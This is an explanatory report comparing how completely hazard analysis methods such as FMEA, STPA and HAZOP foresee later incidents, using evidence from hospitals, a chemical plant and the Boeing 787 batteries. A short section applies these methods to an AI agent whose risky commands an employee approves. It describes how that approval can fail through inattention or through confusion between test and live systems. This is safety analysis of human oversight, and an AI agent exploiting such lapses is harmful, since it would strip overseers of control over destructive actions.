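With lists of 61 and 72 risks and roughly 23 matches, this gives a total of about 190. The two workshops together found about 110 different risks, which would leave about 80 that neither found. The exact figure is unreliable because it depends heavily on whether partial matches, such as "unaware of patient transport needs" and "failure to identify special requirements", are treated as the same risk. If partial matches count as full ones, the total falls to about 150, and if they count as nothing, it rises to nearly 260.

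The difference between the lists is also hard to attribute to the methods alone, because the groups consisted of different people and one had three times as long. Two groups using the same method might have disagreed nearly as much. Potts and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Shebl and colleagues in which two groups applied FMEA to the same process of care. The groups described the process in similar ways but had few risks in common.

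The more revealing comparison was with what had already gone wrong. The clinic was already running, and staff and researchers had investigated a series of critical incidents to find their root causes. These investigations pointed to poor communication with other health services, especially family doctors, as a major problem, and the interviews also suggested that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between organisations. Both workshops largely missed this. They also missed several hazards that other work had raised:

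- Neither group mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles, although the clinics take blood.
- Neither raised the possibility that the clinic's electronic record and the patient's own paper record might disagree.
- Both paid little attention to the reliability of the machines that test the blood, which the service's governance board had discussed at length.
- The FMEA group did raise patients' understanding of their treatment as a general problem, but set it aside because it didn't fit the structure of the exercise.

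Potts and colleagues attribute the neglect of other organisations to the task diagram, which covered only the steps that the service controlled. They say patient education, the premises and the blood-testing machines were neglected because a diagram of successive steps has no natural place for them. Two lists based on this diagram could have agreed perfectly and still left out all of these. Nine of the ten participants nevertheless thought that their workshop had identified the most serious hazards in patients' care.

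The study by Potts and colleagues is some of the best evidence that workshop participants can agree with each other and still miss what happens in practice. However, the researchers compared the workshops with the incident investigations qualitatively, without counting matches, so the study does not show what share of the investigations' findings the workshops had foreseen. The workshops were also shorter than experts usually recommend.

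### Scoring analysts against a reference list

Another approach is to write a reference list of hazards, treat it as correct and score analysts against it. Unlike a simple count of hazards, this method shows false alarms. A team that listed everything imaginable would find every hazard and score highest on a simple count, even though its list would be useless.

*Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (2021) applies this approach to three methods that analyse a system as a whole: STPA, Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork Broken Links (EAST-BL) and the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System (Net-HARMS). Analysts use EAST-BL to examine what happens when connections between people, tasks and information fail, and Net-HARMS to find risks in tasks and in how tasks affect each other. Reliability here means that the same person produces the same results on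 a second attempt, and validity means agreement with a reference analysis. Both definitions differ slightly from Suokas's.

The scoring comes from signal detection theory, which sorts answers into four groups. A hit is a risk on both the analyst's list and the reference list. A miss is on the reference list only, and a false alarm is on the analyst's list only. A correct rejection is a possible risk that neither includes. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, in *Testing the Reliability and Validity of Net-HARMS*, combined the four in a single number, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

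MCC = (hits × correct rejections − false alarms × misses) ÷ √[(hits + false alarms) × (hits + misses) × (correct rejections + false alarms) × (correct rejections + misses)]

An MCC of 1 means perfect agreement with the reference list, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose there are 150 possible risks, 50 of which are on the reference list. An analyst lists 60 risks, and 35 of them are on the reference list. That makes 35 hits, 25 false alarms, 15 misses and 75 correct rejections, which gives an MCC of about 0.43. The analyst found 70 percent of the risks on the reference list, but more than 40 percent of the entries on the analyst's own list were false alarms.

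STPA identified the most risks of the three methods. However, all three had only weak to moderate reliability and validity, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. This gives little support for choosing STPA because its lists are longer, though it doesn't establish that the methods are equally good. The reliability result is also troubling, because some of the disagreement between teams has nothing to do with the method or the team's background if analysts produce noticeably different lists when they repeat their own work.

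Combining several people's analyses seems to help. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat and Salmon found that individuals performed poorly with Net-HARMS, but that validity improved significantly and reached a high level when the researchers pooled the individuals' analyses. This may be because each hazard has more chances of being found. If five people search independently and each has a 40 percent chance of finding a hazard, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one of them finds it. Real groups will do worse because people tend to miss the same things, and pooling also combines everyone's false alarms.

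Dallat and Salmon also asked experts to review the false alarms, and concluded that some may have been credible risks. This is a serious problem for the whole approach, because a reference list is only another analysis of the same system. If an analyst identifies a hazard that the experts overlooked, it counts as a false alarm and lowers the analyst's score, even if the hazard later injures someone.

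### FMEA and STPA on the same car

Several comparisons suggest that STPA finds hazards that FMEA leaves out. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes one by Ishimatsu and colleagues on a Japanese cargo spacecraft that supplies the International Space Station. They reported that STPA identified all the causes of losses found in the traditional analyses, plus others involving software and how the parts of the system fitted together. In another comparison, Fleming and colleagues applied STPA to a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over the ocean, and found 19 safety requirements that were in neither of the two official documents.

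However, Sulaman and colleagues point out that STPA's developers had carried out or taken part in the earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA. That doesn't make the results wrong, but people who invent a method are usually especially good at using it, and analysts who study a system after others have published a safety analysis of it may benefit from reading that analysis first. Extra requirements are also an improvement only if the hazards behind them are real.

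Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA and FMEA on a car system that detects obstacles, warns the driver and brakes automatically if the driver does not respond. One researcher had already analysed the system with STPA. A second applied FMEA to the same documents without reviewing the STPA results, and spent about as long on it. The first then matched the two sets of hazards, and the second checked the matches and found one more match. They sorted the hazards into five types, such as software errors, human errors and errors in the interaction between components. They defined an effective method as one that finds many relevant hazards and few irrelevant ones.

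They concluded that the two methods gave similar results, which is surprising given how differently the methods work in principle. This is probably partly because the FMEA was broader than the textbook version. Its table covered software functions as well as physical parts, and included wrong specifications and an attacker who impersonates a measuring device. One row concerned the change from automatic to manual braking, which could fail because of a software defect in handling events. That is close to the sort of hazard that STPA's supporters expect FMEA to miss. Apparently, an analyst who knows that interactions matter can include them in either method.

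The FMEA rated each problem by multiplying three scores from 1 to 5, for severity, probability and difficulty of detection. The braking failure scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 out of 125. The attack also had the maximum severity, but it scored only 5 × 1 × 3 = 15 because the analyst considered it very unlikely. Sulaman and colleagues call the number misleading in such cases. A team that works down the list from the highest score could reach the attack very late or never.

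One person applied STPA and another applied FMEA, so the study can't separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. The same two people decided what counted as a match, and they worked from patents and published descriptions instead of a manufacturer's full design. The study is good evidence against assuming that STPA always finds much more than FMEA. But no step of the comparison used crash reports or faults from cars on the road, so it can't show which method would have anticipated more accidents.

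Other work suggests that the choice of method sometimes matters. Sulaman and colleagues describe an experiment by Stålhane and Sindre that compared FMEA with misuse cases, a technique from software security that starts from the ways people might use a system wrongly. Misuse cases were better for failures involving users, while FMEA was better for failures in the system's inner workings. This is a reason to use both, since nobody knows beforehand which kind of failure will cause the next accident.

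### A blind test on a nuclear plant system

A stronger experiment would give analysts the design of a system that has already had an accident, without telling them about the accident, and check whether their lists include it. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the research organisation of the American electricity industry, arranged roughly this kind of comparison for high-pressure coolant injection, which pumps water into a nuclear reactor after a leak while the pressure inside is still high. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, a set of slides that teaches STPA, describes the comparison as a "Blind study to test multiple methods", meant to find out which of them could identify the accident.

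If "blind" has its usual meaning, this design avoids two problems with the other comparisons. The analysts' lists are compared with what happened in operation instead of with another team's opinion, and the analysts can't adjust their lists to fit the outcome. The design comes much closer to measuring the share of later risks that analysts foresaw than anything the defence contractors did.

But one accident is very little evidence. A method that would find only half of all accident scenarios has an even chance of finding the one in the test, and a method that would find 90 percent would miss it one time in ten. The choice of accident can also favour one method. STPA has the advantage if every part worked and the danger came from the control logic, whereas FMEA has it if a pipe cracked. The result also depends on how specific an entry must be to count. "Coolant injection does not start when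 needed" would cover almost any accident with this system, but would give a designer very little idea of what to change.

For these reasons, EPRI's comparison should be kept separate from accounts of it by people who teach STPA. A statement that STPA "found the accident" could mean that the analysts wrote down the sequence of events before anyone told them about it, or that somebody later recognised the accident in a more general entry. These would be very different achievements, and only the original worksheets, with the organisers' rules for judging them, could show which one occurred.

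The distinction matters because STPA's developers, Leveson and Thomas, write in their handbook that it can identify early in development the "unknown unknowns" that were "previously only found in operations". This may well be true of some hazards, particularly those already present in the control logic. But the claim is about hazards that appear in operation, so a longer list at the design stage doesn't establish it. Testing it would take a series of systems for which analysts completed an STPA before deployment, and a count of how many later incidents those analyses had identified.

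Engineers in the nuclear industry have since developed HAZCADS, a method that combines STPA with fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to its possible causes. They combined the two partly because no single method seemed adequate for the hazards of digital controls. This is a sensible response to the comparisons, but the combined analysis is still done at the design stage.

### Hazard analysis applied to AI

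Researchers have begun to apply FMEA and STPA to machine learning, where the first difficulty is deciding what the parts are. If an AI agent writes and runs software for a company and an employee approves its risky commands, an FMEA team might list the model, the restricted environment where it runs commands, and the approval step. The model could write faulty code, the environment could fail to block internet access, and the employee could approve a command without reading it.

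An STPA team would draw the control structure and examine each command in it. The employee might approve a deletion before the agent has finished making a backup. The employee might also stop the agent too late, or stop it halfway through a change and leave a database unusable. The team would then ask how each of these could happen. For example, the employee may believe that the agent is working on a test copy when it is connected to the live system. The company could then lose its customers' data even though the model produced the command it was supposed to and the approval button worked.

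Exercises like this can show that a method produces sensible entries for an AI system. This is useful because many people doubted that techniques for pumps and pipes would transfer, but even the defence study met a higher standard. A developer would need at least a second team to learn how complete the entries are, preferably one that had not read the first team's threat models. It would also need to keep the dated list and compare it with incidents after release to learn whether the entries anticipate later risks.

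Overlap between the hazard lists of two AI teams is likely to be especially misleading, because safety staff at different developers read the same published threat models, follow the same incidents and move between the same few companies. If both teams also ask a language model for a first draft of the hazards, they may receive much the same list, even if they never speak to each other. A large overlap would then mostly reflect the similarity of the drafts.

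Many of the hazards also depend on how people use the system once it is running. An employee who reads every command carefully in the first week may start approving them without looking after several thousand have been harmless. Neither method could determine before release when this will happen or which new tasks the company will have given the agent by then.

Probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed largely for nuclear plants, also estimates how likely each path from a hazard to a loss is. For an AI agent, this would mean estimating how often the model proposes a dangerous command, how often the environment fails to block it and how often the employee approves it. Simply multiplying these rates would assume that the failures are independent, which is the same mistake as treating three versions of a program as independent. A confusing command may fool the employee for the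 same reason that it got past the automatic check. The estimates make the team's assumptions easier to criticise, but they cover only the paths that someone has already identified.

### What agreement can show

Disagreement between teams is more informative than agreement. If two competent teams each find credible hazards that the other missed, both lists are incomplete, and someone can act on this immediately, as the British ministry did. Potts and colleagues argue similarly that if two methods are both claimed to find all the significant risks, and their results differ substantially, at least one of the claims must be false. Agreement doesn't show that the claims are true, because both methods can miss the same risks.

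High agreement suggests that the result doesn't depend much on who took part, and that the documents were clear enough for different people to read them the same way. It may also show that a team has dealt with the obvious hazards. A regulator choosing between two suppliers would reasonably want to know this.

Whether a team will also find later risks depends on two things that these experiments leave out. Suppose a fraction c of the incidents after deployment comes from hazards that analysts could have found in the design, and the team finds a fraction d of those. For the remaining incidents, which come from later changes, the team finds a smaller fraction e by imagining what might change. Then:

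Foreseen share = c × d + (1 − c) × e

Comparing teams gives an estimate of d, usually too high because the teams share blind spots, but no estimate of c or e. This example assumes that d is 87 percent, close to the defence contractors' result, and that e is 10 percent. If c, the share of incidents that come from hazards in the original design, is 80 percent, then the foreseen share of all incidents is about 72 percent. If c is 40 percent, the foreseen share falls to about 41 percent, even though the team and its list are the same.

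These values of c and e are invented, and they surely vary between systems. The value of c is probably high for a pump that does one job for 20 years and low for a general-purpose AI model that gains new users and tools every month. Better experiments before deployment could measure d more accurately, for example by using teams with different training and setting the rules for matching in advance. Measuring c and e requires keeping the original list of hazards and waiting for incidents. The winning contractor's hazard log from the end of the assessment phase would be a good first list to use.

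## Hazard lists compared with incidents reported in operation

Few organisations have compared a hazard list with later incidents and published the result. Most that have are hospitals, which use FMEA fairly often and already collect incident reports from their staff. In these studies, researchers check whether the FMEA team had listed the failure mode behind each reported incident, meaning the particular way a step went wrong.

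The timing of the hazard list matters a great deal. Before deployment, a team has to imagine how people will use the new system. A team that analyses a running service can describe what it sees every day. It may also have heard about incidents that have already happened, so its score may partly reflect what it remembers.

### Smart pumps before and after their launch

The Wisconsin hospital's infusion pumps are the best test case because the team did its analysis before nurses began using the pumps on patients. Staff then reported 18 failure modes. The team had already identified 13 of them, or 72 percent, according to Wetterneck and colleagues.

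The share rises to 14 out of 18, or 78 percent, if the free flow of nitroglycerin counts as foreseen, which is one of the two ways people at the hospital described it. Chance adds more uncertainty than this judgement does. If the 18 failure modes are a random sample of everything that could go wrong with the pumps, the 95 percent confidence interval for the original share runs from about 49 to 87 percent.

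### Listed failures on a reporting screen

A team at a university hospital in Erlangen, Germany, had already listed 23 ways in which ordinary radiotherapy could go wrong between a patient's admission and treatment. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* (Kornek, Lotter and colleagues, 2024) describes how the department then added this list to its reporting screens, with a button for each failure mode. Staff who noticed a problem pressed the matching button, or another one to open a new issue, and classified the problem as an adverse event, a near miss or an inconvenience. Safety officers corrected misfiled reports. When an issue was new, a safety officer worked backwards from the event to the failures that could have contributed to it, and an FMEA meeting reviewed the result.

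In 15 months the staff sent 304 reports, of which 133 were relevant to the risk assessment. Many of the others concerned software crashes, time pressure and similar complaints. The safety officers linked 91 of the 133 (68 percent) to failure modes on the original list. The other 42 led them to add 16 new failure modes. The team wrote the original list before these incidents, but the department was already treating patients in this way at the time.

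### Running services checked against their records

Three other studies compared an FMEA of a running service with incidents recorded by that service. At the University of Washington Medical Center, a team listed 63 ways planning could go wrong for stereotactic body radiation therapy, which delivers a few large, precisely aimed doses to a tumour. *Validating FMEA output against incident learning data* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2015) compared the list with 33 near misses that staff had reported over about two and a half years. The team had anticipated 20 of them.

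Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, compared a list of failure modes with reported incidents in lung radiotherapy at an English cancer centre. Two oncologists, two physicists and three radiographers agreed on 36 failure modes, which took about 30 hours of staff time. One physicist had drafted most of the list from old risk assessments and his own knowledge. Staff had reported 38 incidents among the 750 patients treated in the two years to March 2019, and 25 of the incidents matched an entry on the list.

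*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) covers the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin, in two English teaching hospitals. Two groups of staff met in 2009 to analyse how colleagues prescribed, gave and monitored the drugs. The researchers then found 22 incidents reported from January 2006 to January 2009 that fell within the scope of the analysis. The groups had listed 13 of these. Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses and two were prescriptions for the wrong route.

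The incidents happened before the groups made their lists, so this was hardly a test of foresight. Omitted doses were the most common type of incident on file and had occurred in the participants' own hospitals, yet neither group listed them. Another doctor who looked at the list afterwards also found no mention of checking for allergies or recording the patient's weight and age.

| Study | What the team analysed | Foreseen | Share | List written before deployment? | List written before the incidents? |
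|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wetterneck and colleagues | Smart infusion pumps | 13 of 18 failure modes | 72% | Yes | Yes |
| Kornek and colleagues | Ordinary radiotherapy | 91 of 133 reports | 68% | No | Yes |
| Gilmore and Rowbottom | Lung radiotherapy | 25 of 38 incidents | 66% | No | Not stated |
| Yang and colleagues | Planning of precise high-dose radiotherapy | 20 of 33 near misses | 61% | No | No |
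| Shebl and colleagues | Use of two antibiotics | 13 of 22 incidents | 59% | No | No |

The five figures are close to each other and to the 71 percent that Suokas gave for HAZOP, but the agreement is partly luck, because the researchers counted different things. Four of the five also come from services that were already running. The figures are therefore weak evidence that teams foresee about two thirds of what later goes wrong.

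### Counting reports or counting kinds of failure

In Erlangen, 68 of the 91 matched reports concerned a single failure mode, in which the outline of a healthy organ was missing, wrong or badly labelled. A doctor draws these outlines on a scan before radiotherapy so that the planner can protect the organs near the tumour. Of the 65 reports about other failures, the team had foreseen only 23, or 35 percent.

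Counting kinds of failure gives a similar answer. The reports matched 11 of the listed failure modes and led to 16 new ones, so the team had foreseen 11 out of 27, or 41 percent. This figure may be slightly too low, because the safety officer added any failure that might have contributed to an event, so one report could add several entries. Still, the difference between 68 and 41 percent is larger than any difference between the studies in the table.

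Both counts are valid. Counting reports helps a manager estimate how many of next year's reports will be unexpected. It is better to count kinds of failure when judging how thoroughly a team searched for hazards, since a problem that recurs every week took no more imagination to list than one that happened once.

Counting incidents by kind can also raise the share that was foreseen. For the antibiotics, the seven omitted doses would count as one miss, so the groups would have overlooked only two kinds of failure. If the 13 matched incidents were of eight kinds, for example, the foreseen share would rise from 59 to 80 percent.

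The choice of denominator can matter just as much. Yang and colleagues report that the FMEA missed 17 percent of failure modes, but they get this by dividing the 13 misses by 76, which is the total from both sources. That total includes 43 failures that the team had listed and nobody had ever reported. Of the near misses that had actually happened, the team missed 39 percent. Any team could improve on the 17 percent by adding more entries that never come true. (The Erlangen paper adds to the confusion by giving 13 of 33 as the number that Yang's team identified, when it is the number they missed.)

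If one treats the incident records as a second list, the same figures allow only a rough capture-recapture estimate of the number of possible failures. Multiplying 63 by 33 and dividing by 20 gives about 104, which is 28 more than the two sources contain combined.

### Incidents that somebody prevented

Hospitals use hazard lists to prevent incidents, and an incident they prevent never appears in the reports. Comparing the lists with the reports therefore undercounts the risks that hospitals correctly foresaw.

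Suppose a hospital has 100 hazards, each of which would cause ten incidents a year without controls. The FMEA team finds 90 of them, and the hospital's controls prevent 80 percent of the incidents those 90 would cause. The known hazards then cause 180 incidents a year, and the ten unknown ones cause 100. The team had identified the hazards behind only 64 percent of the incidents (180 of 280), even though it found 90 percent of the hazards.

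In general, if the team finds a fraction d of the hazards and the controls prevent a fraction k of the incidents from them:

Foreseen share = d × (1 − k) ÷ [d × (1 − k) + (1 − d)]

If the hospital improved its controls to prevent 95 percent of these incidents, the total would fall from 280 to 145 and the foreseen share to 31 percent. The team would seem to have had less foresight, even though patients would be much safer.

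The formula also works in reverse. The lung team's 66 percent would mean that it had found 79 percent of the hazards if the controls prevented half of the incidents, and 91 percent if they prevented 80 percent. Nobody knows the value of k, and real hazards differ enormously in how often they cause incidents. But it is clear that controls make hazard identification look less complete than it was, particularly in services that have been running for years, where staff have already put checks in place for the problems they know about.

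A high share of foreseen incidents can be a bad sign. In Erlangen, the share was high largely because staff kept reporting the same known problem with organ outlines. The department then refined its procedures, templates and training to address it. If the changes work, the share will probably be lower in the next comparison.

### Reports that nobody files, and generous matches

All these studies depend on staff reporting incidents, and staff don't report most of them. Shebl and colleagues cite one comparison in which a reporting system contained only about 6 percent of the adverse events that reviewers found in patients' records, and another in which staff had spontaneously reported 1 percent of prescribing errors. In Erlangen, staff reported about 0.6 incidents per 1,000 treatment sessions, less than half the rate at another centre, and the researchers suspected that incidents were under-reported.

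Missing reports probably bias the foreseen share, because people are unlikely to report foreseen and unforeseen failures equally often. A button labelled with the name of a failure makes that failure easier to notice and report. If half of the incidents were foreseen and staff were twice as likely to report those, the foreseen share would appear to be 67 percent. The bias could also go the other way, because people stop reporting a nuisance that everyone knows about. The share also depends on who reports. Physicists and radiographers reported all 38 of the lung incidents, so mistakes that only a doctor would notice are probably missing.

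Researchers also have to decide what counts as a match. The lung team's list had only two entries for the decision to treat, an unsuitable patient and a poor choice of dose. Staff reported seven incidents at this step, and in five of them a doctor had filled in the electronic form incorrectly. Yet Gilmore and Rowbottom matched four incidents to each entry, which suggests that they counted some of the form errors as foreseen. They acknowledge that their list was fairly coarse. Published FMEAs of radiosurgery, a related treatment, contain from 86 to 409 failure modes, so the share of incidents foreseen is hard to compare between lists.

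### Whether the missed failures were minor

Some evidence suggests that teams tend to overlook less serious hazards. Yang and colleagues found that the 13 missed events were significantly less severe than the failures on the list (p = 0.02). In the lung study, nine of the 13 misses were delays or problems with appointment times, and the failure modes that the researchers added afterwards had an average severity below 3 out of 10.

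But a low average can hide serious cases. *Validating FMEA Against Incident Learning Data* (2014), an earlier conference abstract of Yang's study, reports that three of the 13 missed events were rated severe or critical in the hospital's own incident system. It also places the missed events in the middle half of all failure modes by risk score, whereas the final paper places them in the lower half. The lung team's low scores are also questionable. Gilmore and Rowbottom suggest that FMEA leads people to think about measurable physical harm and so leave out delays and poor communication. A team that overlooks delays because they seem harmless will also give them low scores, though a long enough delay in treating lung cancer could do harm.

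The Erlangen results are less reassuring, because Kornek and colleagues found no significant difference between the risk scores of the 23 original failure modes and those of the 16 new ones (p = 0.954). Seven of the new ones had a severity of 8 out of 10. An error at the admission desk had the highest score. If a clerk mistypes a returning patient's date of birth, the system doesn't find the old record and the clerk creates a second one, so the doctors may never learn that the patient has already had radiation. Staff reported this seven times, and the hospital had no standard check that would have revealed it.

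This comparison has two weaknesses. First, to keep the list practical, the researchers added no failure modes for reports with negligible effects, which raised the scores of the new entries. Second, the risk score, which multiplies three ratings, is a poor measure of danger, as Sulaman and colleagues pointed out. Among the new entries, ambiguous labels that could lead staff to treat the wrong site had a severity of 8 but a score of only 32, while a treatment plan finished late had a severity of 3 and a score of 42. Shebl and colleagues object to multiplying the ratings at all, because a rating of 8 means only "worse than 4", not "twice as bad".

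The Erlangen team had foreseen five of the six adverse events but only 17 of the 31 relevant near misses. The problem with organ outlines caused 14 of those 17. The team had foreseen three of the 17 near misses that had other causes.

None of the five studies can show whether teams foresee disasters, because hardly any disasters occurred. Nobody reported any harm from the lung incidents, and the reports about antibiotics recorded minor harm at worst. By the rule of three, if 750 patients are treated without a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 250, far more than any hospital would tolerate. The lung team listed treating the wrong patient, the worst event it could think of, but ranked it 31st out of 36, with a score of 40 (10 × 2 × 2). Positioning a patient a few millimetres off target ranked fourth, with a score of 252.

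### Whether the predicted frequencies held up

The FMEA teams' predicted frequencies matched the incident reports poorly. The antibiotic groups expected most of the failures to occur at least once a month. Staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year, and the researchers saw little relationship between the predicted frequencies and the number of reports. In the lung study, three failures that the team had rated 8 or 9 out of 10 for frequency were not among the five most often reported.

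Underreporting, rather than poor judgement, may explain most of this discrepancy. An error that happens once a month happens 36 times in three years. If staff report 6 percent of such errors, the database will contain about two of them, and if they report 1 percent, it will most likely contain none. Such a low count can't show that the groups' estimates were too high. Radiographers are also unlikely to file a report each time a patient lies a few millimetres out of position.

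Kornek and colleagues allowed for this by using reports only to raise an estimate. They applied Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which compares two possible rates as the data come in. At each point, the researcher divides the probability of the reports so far at the higher rate by their probability at the experts' rate. With a 10 percent risk of error in each direction, the researcher accepts the higher rate once this ratio reaches 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9.

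After ten months, the test showed that the experts had underestimated how often the problem with organ outlines would occur. They had expected it several times a year, but staff reported it more than four times a month. For the other 38 failure modes, there were too few reports to reject the experts' estimates. Twelve of the original 23 never appeared in a report, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the safeguards were working or people weren't reporting.

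### A chemical plant checked at start-up

The process industries have used HAZOP for far longer than hospitals have used FMEA, but they have published few such comparisons. An early exception is the work of J. R. Taylor at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, who studied the completeness of hazard analyses. Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, argues that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated. Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982), in *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*, applied several methods to a new unit for separating methanol, which is poisonous and highly flammable, from another product. They began when the unit existed only as a drawing and checked the results when engineers started it up in November 1980.

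The team performed a HAZOP on the drawings, then an action error analysis, in which it considered, for each step of the operating procedure, what would happen if the operator acted too early, too late, on the wrong object or not at all. It then worked through a checklist based on about 2,000 accidents elsewhere. These desk analyses and the safety officer's final checks covered about 200 significant hazards. The start-up revealed about 20 more that nobody could have identified from the drawings, so the desk work was roughly 90 percent complete.

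HAZOP alone did much worse, apparently finding only 35 percent of the hazards visible on the drawings. That fits the team's design changes, with 12 made after the HAZOP and 23 more after the action error analysis. Operating procedures weren't available during the HAZOP, so the team had little reason to consider that someone might forget to close a valve after the previous step. This was a serious gap because the unit ran in batches and its normal state changed from one step to the next.

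Start-up brought several kinds of surprise. One drain would have sent a jet of hot water against a neighbouring pipe and splashed the operator, but the drawings weren't detailed enough to show where the pipes ran. The team had considered a blocked condenser but dismissed it because they expected the cooling water to stay warm enough to keep the product from freezing. The water was sometimes colder, and blockages were more frequent than anyone expected.

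The most alarming discovery was that a single controller fault could open the vessel's bottom valve at any time and release boiling methanol. The team had found this problem earlier in a general form, but it had made only some changes, written an ambiguous note about the rest, and never completed the solution. Taylor and colleagues concluded that a team should analyse its solutions again.

Their 90 percent compares the list with problems found at start-up instead of incidents in use, so it is not a foreseen share as the table defines it. It also assumes that the team had found everything by then. They called the report an interim account and wrote that only several years of operation would show how successful the analysis had been. They also proposed measuring what share of the expected loss an analysis finds, instead of what share of the hazards. None of the hospital studies used this measure.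 A team that missed ten small leaks but found the one route to an explosion would do badly on a count of hazards and very well on this measure. But it requires a good estimate of the losses from hazards that the team missed.

People who run HAZOPs tend to be more optimistic. Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that has led many thousands of them, claims that under the right conditions, the accidents that do happen can be found in the HAZOP report. It blames most misses on clients who refuse to pay for an analysis of start-up, shutdown and maintenance. The Danish results partly support that explanation, but the first claim is hard to test. The consultancy gives no counts, and it lists so many conditions (a competent leader, expert members, up-to-date drawings and more) that after any accident somebody could argue that one was missing. By contrast, *Process hazard analysis, hazard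 identification and scenario definition* (Cameron, Mannan and colleagues, 2017) calls hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment and says that neither HAZOP nor FMEA guarantees completeness.

There seem to be no published counts of this kind for aviation or the railways. Both industries keep hazard logs and collect many incident reports, so the comparison should be possible.

### The kinds of failure that teams missed

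Many of the misses in the hospital studies were omissions. Nurses didn't give a dose, radiographers didn't take a weekly image, and a planner didn't add the treatment couch to the scan. Gilmore and Rowbottom noticed that their team had mostly discussed wrong actions and hardly considered missing ones. This is probably the easiest weakness to correct. HAZOP has the guide word "none", STPA's list of unsafe commands starts with a command that isn't given, and the Danish action error sheets had a space for an omitted action. An FMEA team could ask what happens if each step is left out, which would take very little extra time.

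These are also mostly hazards that existed when the teams met. Nurses forgot doses long before 2009, and clerks could already mistype a date of birth. The teams scored low mainly because they missed hazards that analysts could have found (a low d in the earlier formula), and much less because the world had changed (a low c). This makes the results somewhat more hopeful, since better methods can raise d.

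However, the studies were poorly suited to detecting change. Three compared the hazard list with incidents from about the same period or earlier, and Erlangen's reports cover only 15 months. Shebl and colleagues expect any FMEA in a hospital to go out of date quickly as guidelines, technology and junior doctors change. The Wisconsin hospital repeated its pump analysis after 18 months.

One of the new entries in Erlangen may be an early example of this. The department had a deep-learning research model that automatically outlined tumours on scans. It could mistake a bleed for a metastasis, or mark a metastasis that doctors had already treated, and the patient might then receive radiation in the wrong place or for a second time. If the model arrived after the FMEA team had finished, the team had described a process in which only doctors drew the outlines.

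## Accident investigations that went back to the original safety analysis

Unlike the hospital researchers, accident investigators start from a disaster or a near miss, and some have the authority to read what the manufacturer wrote about the hazard years earlier. Those investigators can establish whether engineers listed the hazard, how they rated it and what evidence they used.

### The Boeing 787 batteries

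On 7 January 2013, after the passengers and crew had left, cleaners noticed smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines Boeing 787 at a gate in Boston. A mechanic opened an equipment bay and found two flames on the case of the lithium-ion battery that starts the aircraft's small auxiliary engine. Nine days later, a battery of the same model overheated on an All Nippon Airways 787, and the pilots made an emergency landing at Takamatsu in Japan. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, then grounded the US 787 fleet.

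Boeing had anticipated both events, at least in general terms. The NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the official US investigation, describes a safety assessment that Boeing completed in 2009. The assessment listed a battery venting smoke with fire, which Boeing rated "catastrophic", and a battery venting smoke without fire, which it rated one grade lower. Counting these two entries as predictions would put the share of events foreseen at 100 percent.

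Boeing misjudged the hazards. It estimated that a battery cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours, but the 787 fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours when the two events happened. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two or more events in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000. Japan's transport safety board, the JTSB (2014), later counted three overheating events in fewer than 250,000 hours, at least 120 times the predicted rate.

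GS Yuasa, the battery's manufacturer, had supplied the data for the estimate. About 14,000 of its similar cells were in industrial use, and none had ever vented. But an hour on an aircraft may be much harder on a cell than an hour in a factory. Only the aircraft's cells went through repeated changes of altitude, and the NTSB found no documented comparison of the two uses. The number of cells was probably a lesser weakness. A 787 battery has eight cells, so one venting in 10 million flight hours means one in 80 million cell-hours. By the rule of three, ruling out a higher rate with 95 percent confidence takes 240 million cell-hours without a failure, which 14,000 cells would accumulate in about two years.

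Boeing let the lithium-ion battery run at up to 70°C, a limit it also took from the nickel-cadmium batteries in its other aircraft. In investigators' tests, the lithium-ion cells began to heat themselves at 62°C.

Boeing also misjudged what would happen after one cell failed. A short circuit inside a lithium-ion cell can start thermal runaway, in which heat speeds up the reactions that produce more heat. Boeing's engineers considered whether this could spread to the other cells, and decided that it could not, largely because of a single test in 2006. GS Yuasa had driven a steel nail into one cell of a prototype battery, and the neighbouring cells warmed up without venting. Investigators repeated the test after the two events, under different conditions:

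| Who ran the test | Battery case grounded, as on the aircraft? | Temperature | Did the runaway spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | No | About 10–15°C | No |
| JTSB | No | 30°C | No |
| NTSB and a testing laboratory | No | 70°C | Yes, to all cells |
| JTSB | Yes | 30°C | Yes |
| JTSB | Yes | 70°C | Yes |

GS Yuasa had tested a cool battery with an ungrounded case, the only combination of temperature and grounding that later proved harmless. Investigators ran most combinations only once, so chance may have affected the results, but a few more nail tests in 2006 would probably have revealed the danger.

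In 2006, FAA staff wrote that lithium-ion batteries were much more prone to thermal runaway than older types, and in 2007 the agency required a design for the Boeing 787 that would prevent it. However, Boeing's specification for the battery never said how it should perform with one cell in runaway, so nobody planned a certification test for that. Reviewers at Boeing and the FAA read the safety assessment without noticing the omission.

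Of the five ways a risk can go undetected, this is mainly a case of a team identifying a hazard and then misjudging it. The battery also behaved differently in the test than on the aircraft, and the test result made the misjudgement look reasonable. Boeing could have corrected both problems before the first passenger flight, but a longer list of hazards would not have helped.

### The 737 MAX and the expected pilot

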